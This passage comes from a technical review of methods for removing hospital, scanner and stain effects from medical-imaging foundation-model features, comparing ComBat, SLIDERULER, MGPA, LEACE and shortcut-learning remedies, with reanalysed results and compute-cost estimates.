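Mean subtraction and ComBat have no estimate of the shift for a hospital outside the original data. One could subtract the average shift of the known hospitals instead, but the new hospital's scanner may shift the features in a different direction.

Adding the new hospital to a standard ComBat fit means re-estimating all the parameters, which requires every participating site to cooperate (*Distributed Harmonization*, 2024). The new estimates also change the old sites' corrected features. Suppose two equally large hospitals have means of 0 and 4 on some feature, and correction moves both to 2. If a third hospital of the same size joins with a mean of 8, the common mean becomes 4. The old hospitals' corrected values all move up by 2, so a task model trained on the earlier values now receives different inputs.

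*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends aligning every site to one fixed reference site. A new hospital then needs only its own samples and the reference parameters, and the other hospitals' features stay the same. *Distributed Harmonization* proposes letting similar sites share parameters. New data can then use their group's parameters, but this helps only if the new site resembles a known one.

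Estimates of how many samples ComBat needs come mainly from brain imaging. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review, gives a minimum of about 20 to 30 subjects and warns that adding covariates can make small samples less reliable. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* found, using 358 matched participants from two sites, that estimates of the effect of age were reliable only with more than 162 participants in total. Both figures refer to numbers of people rather than image tiles, and they may not apply to pathology features.

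### ComBat on the features of brain foundation models

ComBat may fail to remove all site information even when it has data from every site. Tao and colleagues tested it on features from BrainLM and SwiFT, two foundation models for functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They compared these with conventional connectivity features, which measure how strongly activity in different brain regions is correlated. The table shows accuracy on ADHD-200, a collection of scans from children and adolescents that Tao and colleagues divided into nine sites.

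| Features | Site, linear classifier | Site, nonlinear classifier | ADHD diagnosis, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 73.7% → 19.7% | 69.3% → 34.7% | 66.2% → 63.6% |
| BrainLM | 93.9% → 27.2% | 89.9% → 64.0% | 65.4% → 65.4% |
| SwiFT | 88.6% → 31.1% | 85.1% → 52.2% | 70.2% → 60.1% |

The paper concludes that ComBat reduced site prediction less for the foundation models than for connectivity features. In percentage points, this holds only for the nonlinear classifier. The linear classifier's accuracy fell more for the foundation models, but from a higher starting point. Always guessing the largest site would be right about 28% of the time, so ComBat left the linear classifier with almost no useful information about the site, as one would expect from a method that mainly equalises site means. The nonlinear classifier could still use a lot of site information. With BrainLM's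 features, its accuracy rose after ComBat on two other datasets, from 50.5% to 53.6% and from 60.8% to 67.0%.

The paper also reports that diagnosis prediction was essentially unaffected. This is weak evidence that ComBat preserved the biological signal, because there was little diagnostic signal to lose. About 64% of participants did not have ADHD, so always answering "no ADHD" would be nearly as accurate as most of the classifiers. With SwiFT's features, however, the linear classifier lost ten points. Two of the nine sites supplied no patients with ADHD, so part of this loss may have occurred because the classifier could no longer use site to predict diagnosis.

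Participants from every site appeared in both training and test data, so this experiment doesn't show how ComBat would perform at a new site. Tao and colleagues suggest that controlling for site during pretraining or fine-tuning may work better, but they did not test this.

### Estimating a new scanner's shift from one slide

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, present SLIDERULER, a correction trained on paired scans from multiple scanners, one of which serves as the reference. It uses these pairs to find the directions in feature space that change most between scanners. It needs neither a scanner label nor paired scans from the new scanner.

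To correct one region of a new slide, SLIDERULER uses nine other regions on the same slide. It matches each of them to similar tissue in a bank of features from the reference scanner, ignoring the scanner-sensitive directions. It estimates the scanner's shift from the typical difference between these regions and their matches. It then adjusts this estimate for the region being corrected, using a linear map learned from the paired scans, and subtracts the result.

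Hou and Huang tested SLIDERULER on the 48 slides of the SCORPION dataset. They measured how far a region's features were from those of the same region on the reference scanner. They ran the test both with and without the tested scanner in the training pairs. The table shows how much each method reduced the average distance for two encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath.

| Correction | Prost40M, known scanner | Prost40M, new scanner | DistillPath, known scanner | DistillPath, new scanner |
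|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the scanner's mean shift | 39% | 15% | 21% | 10% |
| Linear map to the reference features | 48% | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| SLIDERULER | 39% | 26% | 21% | 16% |

Subtracting the scanner's mean shift worked about as well as SLIDERULER on known scanners. On a new scanner, it had to use the other scanners' average shift and lost more than half of its benefit. The linear map beat SLIDERULER on Prost40M, but with a new scanner it noticeably increased the distance for 20% of regions, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

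Little of SLIDERULER's benefit came from information specific to the individual slide. When Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with regions from another slide on the same scanner, it kept more than 90% of that benefit. A hospital with many slides might therefore do nearly as well by estimating one shift from all of them.

The experiment did not include a diagnostic task, so it is unclear whether shorter distances lead to better predictions. There is some evidence that the correction preserved differences between tissues. With Prost40M and a new scanner, the share of regions whose nearest match on the reference scanner was the same tissue rose from 93.9% to 99.7%. But all the scans showed the same physical slides, so the results apply to new scanners, not new stains.

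### Adding a few slides from other laboratories

If labelled slides are available, it may be simpler to include some in the task model's training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested this with 14 types of soft-tissue tumours and similar-looking conditions. The researchers first trained task models on 835 slides stained at one London hospital, then tested the models on other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at many institutions, all scanned with the same type of scanner.

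Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 94% to 84% with the encoder UNI-v2 and from 93% to 87% with TITAN. A conventional network without pathology pretraining fell from 82% to 47%. Adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set, about nine per diagnosis, significantly improved overall accuracy on the multi-institution test for four of the seven models. These included UNI-v2 and the conventional network, but not Virchow, TITAN or PRISM.

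No comparison run used 121 additional slides from the London hospital, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The added slides also came from the same collection as the test slides, so the result is better evidence about hospitals represented in training than about new ones.

A separate experiment varied only the scanner. The team trained task models on eight slides per diagnosis from one of three scanners and tested them on slides from an Aperio scanner. UNI-v2 and TITAN performed consistently whichever scanner supplied the training slides. Virchow did noticeably worse when the training slides came from one of the other scanners, even though it was among the models that performed best on stains from other hospitals. Good performance on new stains therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a new scanner.

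### The task model also needs testing

A robust encoder doesn't guarantee a robust task model. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. They trained 300 of these themselves, 100 on each of three frozen encoders, varying the random seed, the training settings and the hospitals in the training data. The other six were public models.

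The test data came from 738 patients. The team separated each image into its two dyes, changed either their strength or their colours, and recombined them. The altered images imitated four real staining conditions from the PLISM dataset but kept the same tissue structure. The team then calculated the difference between each model's highest and lowest AUROC across the original and the four altered versions.

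This difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models were only slightly more stable, with a correlation of −0.28 between the difference and AUROC on the original images. Only ten of the 306 models had both an AUROC above 0.90 and a difference below 0.03. Most of the ten used UNI2-h, and none used Virchow2, which had scored better than UNI2-h on the robustness index. One used CTransPath, an older encoder that earlier work had found less robust. Training the task model may therefore partly compensate for a weakness in the encoder.

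No staining condition was best for every model. Stronger staining produced the highest AUROC for 127 models but lowered AUROC by up to 0.044 for others. Schoenpflug and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure the range of stain colours and strengths on their own slides and test their chosen model across that range. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so hospitals also need to check whether a fixed decision threshold still works.

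### Moving to another kind of data

For a new kind of clinical data, users can keep a correction's general approach but have to fit it again. For example, electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the signal depends on the headset, the type of electrode and the reference point for measuring voltage. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that starts from recordings of the same brain activity under different measurement conditions.

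In the earlier two-site example, cancer changes a tile's first number and the site changes the second. Two scans of the same tissue would differ only in the second number, so the method, MGPA, changes only that number, even though the first also helps to predict the site.

MGPA then replaces the second number with its expected value given the first. The second number is 1 at site 1 and 0 at site 0, and site 1 supplies 80% of the cancer tiles and 20% of the normal ones, so the expected value is 0.8 for cancer and 0.2 for normal tissue. After this change, both numbers together predict the site no better than the first alone. Setting the second number to 0.5 for every tile would have the same effect, but the mean squared change would be 0.25 instead of 0.16. Aimoldin and colleagues prove that, for a linear score, using the expected value always requires the smallest change.

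Fitting MGPA requires paired recordings and measurement-condition labels, but no task labels. Applying it to new recordings requires no labels. The table compares MGPA with LEACE in three experiments, using task models trained before the correction.

| Difference between recordings | AUROC for the recording condition: unedited / LEACE / MGPA | AUROC for the task: unedited / LEACE / MGPA |
|---|---|---|
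| Simulated change of reference point | 0.683 / 0.660 / 0.510 | 0.753 / 0.656 / 0.753 |
| Two headsets | 0.989 / 0.980 / 0.946 | 0.728 / 0.728 / 0.735 |
| Wet and dry electrodes | 0.916 / 0.918 / 0.872 | 0.688 / 0.689 / 0.688 |

In the first experiment, the researchers deliberately linked the recording condition to the task in the fitting data. LEACE damaged the task signal, as expected from the two-site example, but MGPA did not. The results with real equipment were much weaker, and classifiers could still easily identify the headset or electrode type. No paired recordings existed for the wet and dry electrodes, so the researchers used artificially altered versions of each recording.

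The researchers also tuned one correction on a single task and applied it to existing models for two other tasks. These models had learned to rely on the headset as a shortcut. One task was to tell responses to faces from responses to watches. When the researchers reversed the link between headset and label, MGPA raised the AUROC on this task from 0.122 to 0.441, and LEACE raised it to 0.384. Both scores are still worse than guessing, and when the original link held, MGPA lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.744. Only eight people took part in this evaluation.

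Aimoldin and colleagues expect the approach to work in other fields that have comparable pairs. Such pairs are easier to get in some fields than in others. Two EEG headsets can record the same person at the same time, and a laboratory can rescan a glass slide, but a second CT scan would expose a patient to more radiation. The pairs also have to include the change that needs correcting, because a correction fitted to two headsets may not work for a third.

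### A new scanner, 50 unlabelled slides and no paired scans

Suppose a hospital that uses a tumour detector replaces its slide scanner. It has scanned 50 slides on the new scanner, but it has no diagnoses for them and no scans of them from the old scanner.

Several methods need nothing more from the hospital. It can apply stain normalisation, use an adapted encoder with a task model trained on that encoder's features, or use a task model that a developer has trained on paired scans from several other scanners. It can also use SLIDERULER if someone has fitted it to the hospital's encoder with a public dataset such as SCORPION, but SLIDERULER's effect on diagnosis is untested. An eraser fitted on other scanners would also run on the new slides, but it might not remove the shift caused by the new scanner.

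The hospital also has enough slides to try mean subtraction, or ComBat without a disease covariate. With 50 slides from different patients, the random error in a feature's mean is about 0.14 of its standard deviation across slides. A more serious problem is that the share of tumour in these slides may differ from that at the reference hospital, which would bias the correction however many slides the hospital collects. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) describes a similar problem in brain imaging, where ComBat assumes a fairly uniform population at each site but clinics often don't yet know which patients are ill.

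Estimating the shift using only normal tissue could avoid this error. Hou and Huang trained a classifier to find benign glands and supporting tissue in prostate biopsies. When they sampled 512 small areas per scan, only 29 of 105 scans yielded enough of both. Sampling 2,048 areas raised this to 58. They did not show that the shift in normal tissue also applies to tumours.

Without labels from the new scanner, the hospital cannot refit task-conditional LEACE or retrain the task model on its own slides. Paired scans may be easier to get than labels, because the glass slides still exist. If the old scanner still works, rescanning the 50 slides on it would provide pairs without requiring any diagnoses. Carloni and colleagues used about as many specimens (54) for their paired-scan loss, and Hou and Huang trained SLIDERULER on only 32 slides in each run.

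Before deployment, the hospital could measure stain colours and strengths on its 50 slides, then run the detector on labelled public slides altered to match the most extreme values. This would show how accuracy changes with the local stain, but not with changes in focus or image compression that a new scanner may also introduce. The hospital could also alter its own slides in the same way and count how often the prediction changes. Finally, it could compare the number of positive predictions with the usual tumour rate. If 30% of patients normally have a tumour, between 9 and 21 positives among the 50 slides would be unremarkable, so this check would reveal only a large failure.

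None of these checks measures accuracy on the new scanner. Measuring it requires diagnoses from pathologists, and 50 are too few for a precise estimate. If the detector got 45 of the 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 78% and 97%, so a drop of 6 to 10 points, like those in the soft-tissue study, could go unnoticed. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within three points would take nearly 400 slides. The hospital could collect these by running the detector during routine diagnosis without showing its predictions to the pathologists.

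## Which approach does best in direct comparison?

Most of the experiments don't show which method works best, because each compares a single method with no correction. SPECTRA's developers and Filiot and colleagues compared encoders before and after adaptation. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, the Oslo team compared task models trained with and without its robustness losses. Ranking the methods by the gains reported in separate papers would be misleading, because the papers differ in much more than the method.

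### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison uses the same encoder for every method, because a weak encoder leaves more room for improvement. SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's robustness index by 0.366 but Virchow2's by only 0.048. Another method that raised Virchow2's index by 0.1 would have about twice SPECTRA's gain on that encoder, but would seem worse if compared with SPECTRA's gain on Phikon-v2.

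The result also depends on the task and the test sites. Removing information about the hospital helps when that information misleads the task model, but it can reduce accuracy when the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the test data. In the EEG experiment with two headsets, the same correction had both effects.

Methods also need different information, from site labels alone to diagnoses or paired scans. If one method does best, its extra information may be the reason, and a simpler method might have done as well with the same information.

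The last requirement is that all methods are tuned equally. The Oslo team used 560 training runs for each encoder in each task to find the best strength for its robustness losses, so a competing method run once at its default settings would be at a disadvantage. The tuning data should also come from hospitals that are not in the final test.

### Correcting the image or the features

Batch correction of frozen features was among the post-hoc corrections that reduced but did not eliminate hospital-driven errors on PathoROB, according to SPECTRA's developers. BIFOLD describes no comparison with a retrained encoder, so the result doesn't show that correcting features works as well as retraining the encoder.

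Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested Macenko normalisation, which corrects images, and gradient reversal, which corrects features, on the same frozen encoders. Neither narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar institutions much. Normalisation helped more when they reversed the link between hospital and tissue. It seems to have weakened a shortcut more than it prepared the classifiers for a new hospital.

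A recent test of ComBat, in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a fair comparison. It used four tasks, each with two diagnoses and slides from two hospitals. For each task, the training sets were equal in size, but the link between hospital and diagnosis grew from none to complete in five steps. The test slides had no such link.

They combined six frozen encoders with two aggregators, the networks that turn tile features into a prediction for the whole slide. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the tiles, while TransMIL is a transformer, which also lets tiles influence one another. They ran each of the 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task with and without ComBat.

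The outcome measure, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against the strength of the link, which amounts to an average over all strengths. The table shows ComBat's effect on each task.

| Task | Combinations that improved | Average change in AUCC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Metastasis in lymph nodes | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| Benign or malignant skin tumour | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| Type of lung cancer | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
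| Type of breast cancer | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |

There is no sign of a general benefit from ComBat. It made 34 of the 48 combinations worse, and the average change was −0.63 points. Half of the changes were smaller than one point, and the paper gives no error ranges for them, so single results mean little. The 12 combinations for each task also share the same slides, so they are not independent evidence.

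However, AUCC mixes accuracy with robustness. Suppose one classifier's balanced accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 60% as the link grows, while another's stays at 74%. The first has an AUCC of 75 and the second 74, even though only the first depends on the hospital. ComBat may therefore have made some classifiers less dependent on the hospital while lowering their overall accuracy, but the published scores don't separate the two effects.

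It is also unclear why the result is worse than BIFOLD's summary suggests. Carretero and colleagues write that ComBat preserves biological variation, but they don't say which slides they fitted it on or whether they gave it the diagnoses. These choices matter here because ComBat can remove part of the disease signal when hospital and diagnosis are linked.

The choice of encoder had a much larger effect than ComBat. With ABMIL and no correction, the average AUCC over the four tasks ranged from 67.3 for Kaiko to 85.0 for CONCH. CONCH came first, or within 0.3 points of first, on every task with either aggregator. The choice of aggregator mattered less, with ABMIL ahead by 1.2 points on average.

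However, a hospital can't rely on an encoder's reputation, because Kömen and colleagues found that the encoders with the best published accuracy tended to reveal the source hospital most clearly. A good robustness index is no guarantee either. In Carretero and colleagues' experiment, KEEP, which like CONCH learned from images and text, was one of the two most robust encoders by that measure. But with ABMIL, it had the lowest AUCC of all six encoders on the lymph-node slides.

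### Rebalancing the data or changing the objective

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten ways of training a network when the data contain a known shortcut. They trained the networks from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about task models built on a frozen foundation model.

One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans, where the shortcut was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of image detail. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images but in only 5% of the images in the hardest test.

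Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, repeats images from the rare combinations of label and shortcut until all four combinations are equally common. Each rare image then appears about 19 times as often as a common one. This changes the training data for the task, not the data used to pretrain the foundation model.

The other remedies change the objective. Gradient reversal penalises features that reveal the shortcut. Three further methods split the features into two halves, train one half to predict the label and the other to predict the shortcut, and penalise dependence between them:

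- Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in one half are also far apart in the other.
- The mutual-information method trains an extra network to estimate how much one half reveals about the other.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distributions of the two halves differ.

The table gives the AUROC for the label in the hardest test, first without and then with rebalancing.

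| Objective | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.90 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best methods were mutual information and distance correlation combined with rebalancing. They prefer the combination because it trains faster. On the chest X-rays, it took three minutes to converge, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information alone. A third dataset, of handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, gave a similar ranking.

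On the chest X-rays, though, rebalancing alone did practically as well as either, since the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The evidence for adding a special objective comes mainly from the retinal scans, where the shortcut was artificial. Even there, rebalancing alone varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

Distance correlation probably needed rebalancing because its penalty otherwise conflicts with the task. If sex and fluid agree in 95% of the training images, a half that predicts sex correctly and a half that predicts fluid correctly cannot be independent. He and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises in concept erasure, and balancing the data removes it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the conflict also applies to the mutual-information method, which did well without rebalancing.

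MMD had a different problem. Müller and Berens used a formula that scores the two halves on how closely their distributions match, so two identical halves would get a perfect score even though they aren't independent. This is a simpler explanation for the results than their suggestion that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. After training with MMD and rebalancing, a nearest-neighbour classifier could still detect the filter in retinal scans with 96% accuracy from the half meant for drusen, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

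The same check shows why the ranking depends on the outcome measured. Rebalancing alone left the filter detectable with 80% accuracy, while adding distance correlation reduced this to 55%, close to guessing. Rebalancing would count as a failure if methods were scored by how well they hide the shortcut, even though it raised AUROC in the hardest test from 0.74 to 0.90.

Gradient reversal did far worse than rebalancing on the chest X-rays but slightly better on the retinal scans. Its performance evidently depends on the data, so it is less surprising that Zhang and Zhang, Wu and colleagues got conflicting results with it in pathology.

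The ranking may also not hold for weaker shortcuts. On the digits, no method helped substantially until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of the training images. Gains appeared at around 90% on the retinal scans, while several methods already helped at 70 to 85% on the chest X-rays. A laboratory whose hospitals differ only moderately in their cancer rates may therefore see little benefit from any of these methods. The networks also had only four output features, far fewer than a pathology encoder has, and the benchmark covered one known shortcut at a time.

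Müller and Berens describe two other remedies without testing them. The first is distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the output, and sometimes the intermediate layers, of a teacher trained on curated or balanced data. The second is fine-tuning a trained network while masking or reweighting the parameters linked to the shortcut. Both would fit well in this benchmark, because a teacher trained on balanced data uses much the same information as rebalancing.

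### Does a pathology encoder make a robustness objective unnecessary?

In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) tested a better encoder and a better objective in one experiment. Their objective, SICA, trains the network to give the same features and the same prediction for two randomly recoloured versions of each image. It also mixes style statistics between training images and aligns the features of each class across hospitals.

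Hua and Zhou simulated five hospitals by dividing a public collection of oral tissue images into five groups and recolouring each group in its own way. They repeatedly trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, comparing SICA with nine other methods on the same network, pretrained on ordinary photographs. SICA had the highest average AUROC, 0.906, but its lead over the best alternatives was not statistically decisive.

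Hua and Zhou then repeated the experiment with features from a frozen pathology encoder. SICA raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.934, so the encoder did not make the objective redundant. The gain of 0.011 is small, but differences between encoders cannot explain it because both scores use the same features. They also report that most of the encoder's benefit appeared only when the task model was trained to be robust to stain.

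The comparison included a network with the same architecture pretrained on photographs, to isolate the effect of pathology pretraining. Pathology pretraining helped with changes of stain but not of magnification.

The test suits SICA better than a real hospital would. The artificial hospitals differ only in colour, and the researchers produced those differences with the same kind of recolouring that SICA uses in training. Real hospitals also differ in tissue thickness, chemical processing and optics. Hua and Zhou found 28 identical copies filed under both "cancer" and "normal" among the collection's 1,224 images, so they removed these and reran the comparison.

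The last test by Hua and Zhou used images from 150 patients at other institutions, taken at a different magnification. Every method, including SICA, fell to the level of guessing, so the ranking on artificial stains did not help in choosing a method for these patients. Hua and Zhou attribute the drop to how much tissue each image showed, which none of the methods had addressed.

### Filtering and later removal in language models

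Researchers have compared filtering the pretraining data with correcting a model afterwards, but for language models and a different kind of robustness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of some models. They compared these with models that were trained on the unfiltered text and then given safeguards intended to suppress the knowledge. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge through further training, the filtered models resisted for much longer.

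Robustness in that experiment means resistance to deliberate tampering rather than stability under a new scanner or stain. The result suggests that suppressing something a model has learned can be less thorough than leaving it out of training. But developers filter out a dangerous subject by deleting documents about it, and the stain can't be deleted from a slide. Rahbar's untrained network also revealed the site of a brain scan, so filtering alone may not stop an encoder's output from revealing the hospital.

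### Comparisons that are still missing

Most pairs of approaches have no direct comparison in pathology, and the existing ones are incomplete.

| Approaches | Direct comparison |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and feature editing | Carretero and colleagues varied the encoder and ComBat, but the encoders differed in much more than their data |
| Pretraining and later changes to the weights | Language models only, for resistance to tampering |
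| Pretraining and task-model training | Hua and Zhou, with artificial changes of stain |
| Encoder adaptation and feature editing | None found |
| Encoder adaptation and task-model training | None found |
| Image or feature correction and task-model training | Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared stain normalisation with gradient reversal, which trains an adapter for one task |

The missing comparison between encoder adaptation and feature editing matters most to users, because both repair an existing encoder. A researcher could make it without new slides by fitting LEACE on the matched PLISM tiles that SPECTRA trained on and applying it to the original encoder's features. Because the tiles are matched, LEACE would be unlikely to remove disease information along with stain. With 50 combinations of scanner and stain, it would remove at most 49 of Phikon-v2's 1,024 dimensions.

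The researcher could then train the same task models on the original, edited and adapted features and test them on the 38 CPTAC tasks, which played no part in choosing SPECTRA's settings. If the edited features did as well as the adapted ones, changing the encoder's weights would have been unnecessary for those tasks.

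## What does each approach cost, and what can be reused?

If edited features worked as well in task models as features from an adapted encoder, a laboratory could choose the cheaper option. Researchers mostly report compute, but compute is often not the largest cost. A laboratory may also need labels, paired scans and access to the encoder's weights. It may have to extract its stored features again, retrain its task models and validate them against pathologists' diagnoses.

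The table shows how often each cost arises. It leaves out the local check that every method needs at a new hospital.

| Approach | Once | Each new site or scanner | Each task | Stored features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining again | Slides, compute | Usually nothing | Retraining, validation | Extract again |
| Encoder adaptation | Encoder weights, paired scans, some compute | New pairs if the scanner is too unfamiliar | Retraining, validation | Extract again |
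| LEACE | Site labels | Site labels and refitting if the scanner is new | Retraining, validation | Edit directly |
| Task-conditional LEACE | Site labels | Site and task labels, refitting if the scanner is new | Task labels, fitting, retraining, validation | One edited copy per task |
| Alignment to a fixed reference site | Reference statistics | Samples to estimate the shift | Validation at the new site | Edit the new site's only |
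| Robustness loss | Paired scans | New pairs if the scanner is too unfamiliar | Task labels, tuning, training, validation | Keep |

Of these approaches, only alignment to a reference site can leave existing task models unchanged, so only the new scanner's results need validation. The other approaches all change either the features or the task model.

### What does pretraining cost?

Published figures for pretraining pathology encoders differ by a factor of more than 30. The table combines training times from *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (2024) with two from *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026). A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

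| Encoder | Parameters | Processors | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 1.1 billion | 8 H100 | 40 hours | 320 |
| UNI | 307 million | 32 A100 | 32 hours | 1,024 |
| SP85M | 86 million | 8 H100 | 635 hours | 5,080 |
| SP22M | 22 million | 12 A100 | 424 hours | 5,088 |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1 billion | 32 H100 | 14 days | 10,752 |

The H100 is a newer and faster processor than the A100, so the GPU-hours are only roughly comparable. The benchmark gives no training time for Virchow or Prov-GigaPath, so the list may leave out the runs that used the most GPU-hours.

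OpenMidnight 1.1 and Midnight-12k have the same architecture and were trained on roughly the same 12,000 public TCGA slides. Grandhi and colleagues put the cost of training OpenMidnight 1.1 at $800, based on a rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, Midnight-12k would have cost about $27,000. OpenMidnight 1.1 still ranked just ahead of Midnight-12k across five types of test in the THUNDER suite.

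Both encoders started from DINOv2 weights that Meta had trained on general images, and the 320 GPU-hours exclude that earlier training. But starting from these weights made little difference to the final result. Before any training on slides, an encoder with DINOv2 weights scored 0.74 on a set of pathology tests, and one with random weights scored 0.37. After the same amount of training on slides, they scored 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

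The price of a final run also excludes the work that led to it. The first version of OpenMidnight had a sign error in one term of its training objective, which pushed features together instead of spreading them apart. Correcting the error required retraining the encoder.

*FoMoH* (2025), which compares foundation models for health records, gives a rough idea of this extra compute. Its final pretraining runs took 0.1 to 3 days each, or about 270 hours in total, on a server with four H100s. With earlier versions of the models included, the total was about 1,400 "compute hours". The final runs were about a fifth of that total if "compute hours" means server time, or nearly four-fifths if it means GPU-hours.

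Using more compute for pretraining does not reliably produce a better encoder. SP22M and SP85M, which the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York trained on its own slides, used more compute than UNI but were less accurate on average at predicting biomarkers such as mutations. This comparison covers only three encoders, and UNI was also trained on more lung tissue, which featured in many of the tests.

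Cheap pretraining does not solve the robustness problem either. OpenMidnight 1.1 had a robustness index of only 0.11 on the lymph-node tiles, compared with 0.48 for Midnight-12k. But the low cost makes the missing experiment on hospital variety affordable. Training an encoder five times on slides from a few hospitals and five times on slides from many would cost about $8,000. TCGA contains tissue from more than 140 institutions, but a central programme digitised the slides, so the experiment would test the effect of hospital variety better than that of scanner variety.

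Most users could not repeat the pretraining of a leading encoder on improved data, whatever their budget. Grandhi and colleagues note that Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath, H-Optimus-0 and Hibou relied largely on private slides and that developers often did not release the complete training code. Adaptation requires only the weights, although a licence may restrict their use (Midnight-12k's was non-commercial). Users who can get only features, for instance through an online service, have to edit those features or change the task model.

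### What does adaptation cost?

SPECTRA, which trains an encoder to give matching features to the same tissue under different stains and scanners, uses far less compute than pretraining. Its full schedule has 500 steps of 1,800 images each, or 900,000 tile views in total, which is less than 2% of the 52.8 million tile views in OpenMidnight 1.1's pretraining. The selected versions came from steps 100 to 200 and needed at most 360,000 tile views.

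According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, a full fine-tuning run took 1.0 to 7.8 hours on two H100s, depending on the encoder. That is 2 to 16 GPU-hours, or about $5 to $40 at OpenMidnight's price per GPU-hour. One GPU did the training while the other measured the robustness index. Testing the fine-tuned encoders on the other benchmarks took more compute than fine-tuning them.

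These figures are low partly because SPECTRA's developers could use the paired scans in the public PLISM dataset. For a type of data with no such dataset, a team would have to create one, which could easily cost more than the training.

A developer can also share the adapters as a small file with people who already have the original weights, because the adapters contain 2.7 to 4.4% as many parameters as the encoder.

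### What does it cost to extract features again?

A laboratory that wants to use a new or adapted encoder on old slides has to process them again, which can be a lot of work. Mount Sinai's pretraining collection, for example, contains 423,563 slides, which take up about 600 terabytes and yield about 3.2 billion tiles, an average of 1.4 gigabytes and about 7,600 tiles per slide.

At two bytes per number, Phikon-v2's features for such a slide would take up only about 15 megabytes. A hospital may therefore keep the features at hand and move the images to slower storage or even delete them, although it would need the images to extract features again.

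If one GPU could process 500 tiles per second, an assumed rate, extracting features for the whole collection would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as pretraining OpenMidnight 1.1. For a large archive, training the new encoder may take less compute than applying it.

LEACE avoids this computation because it works on the stored features. With five hospitals, it needs only about 8,000 multiplications per tile, so most of the time would go into reading and rewriting about 6.6 terabytes of features. For any large archive, an edit of this kind takes less computation than adaptation, but it is the better choice only if the edited features also work well enough.

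### What does a robustness loss cost per task?

A robustness loss penalises a task model for responding differently to two scans of the same slide. It works with existing features, but developers have to tune it again for each task. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* reports "systematic tuning of about 350,000 models". This figure appears to count every saved version of each model, since the 560 runs per encoder and task add up to 8,960 runs, and each run saved 40 versions, for a total of 358,400.

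A laboratory with one encoder and one task would need far fewer runs. For example, trying six strengths of the loss three times each would take 18. The laboratory probably couldn't skip the search, because the best strengths ranged from 7.5 to 150 and only Virchow2 had the same best value for both tasks. These optima don't show how much accuracy or consistency a user would lose with a somewhat different value, so a coarse search may be enough.

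The data for tuning can cost more than the compute. The Oslo team tuned the survival models on 5,575 images, which it made by scanning slides from 1,118 patients with known outcomes on five scanners. The team rented one of the scanners, and it acknowledges that scanning the training slides more than once "may be impractical and expensive".

Paired scans can, however, serve several tasks. The Oslo team trained both its survival and its lymph-node models on four of the same patient groups, so it could reuse many of the scans with only new labels. Carloni and colleagues' method makes reuse even easier because its paired scans need no task labels.

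### When does adapting the encoder pay off?

Adaptation has a large cost at the start, while a robustness loss adds a smaller cost to every task. Let *A* be the compute for adapting the encoder, *R* the compute for extracting features again and *c* the extra compute that a robustness loss requires per task. If every task model needs training either way, adaptation uses less compute once the number of tasks *N* satisfies

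$$N > \frac{A + R}{c}$$

Suppose adaptation takes 50 GPU-hours, enough for three of SPECTRA's longest runs, and re-extraction takes 400 GPU-hours, enough for about 95,000 slides at 500 tiles per second. Suppose also that the robustness loss adds 30 GPU-hours per task. The two approaches then use the same number of GPU-hours at (50 + 400) / 30 = 15 tasks, and adaptation uses fewer in total from the 16th task onwards.

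The result depends heavily on the archive and on how thoroughly the laboratory tunes the loss. All figures in the next table are illustrative.

| Situation | Adaptation | Re-extraction | Extra per task | Equal cost at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50 | 400 | 30 | 15 tasks |
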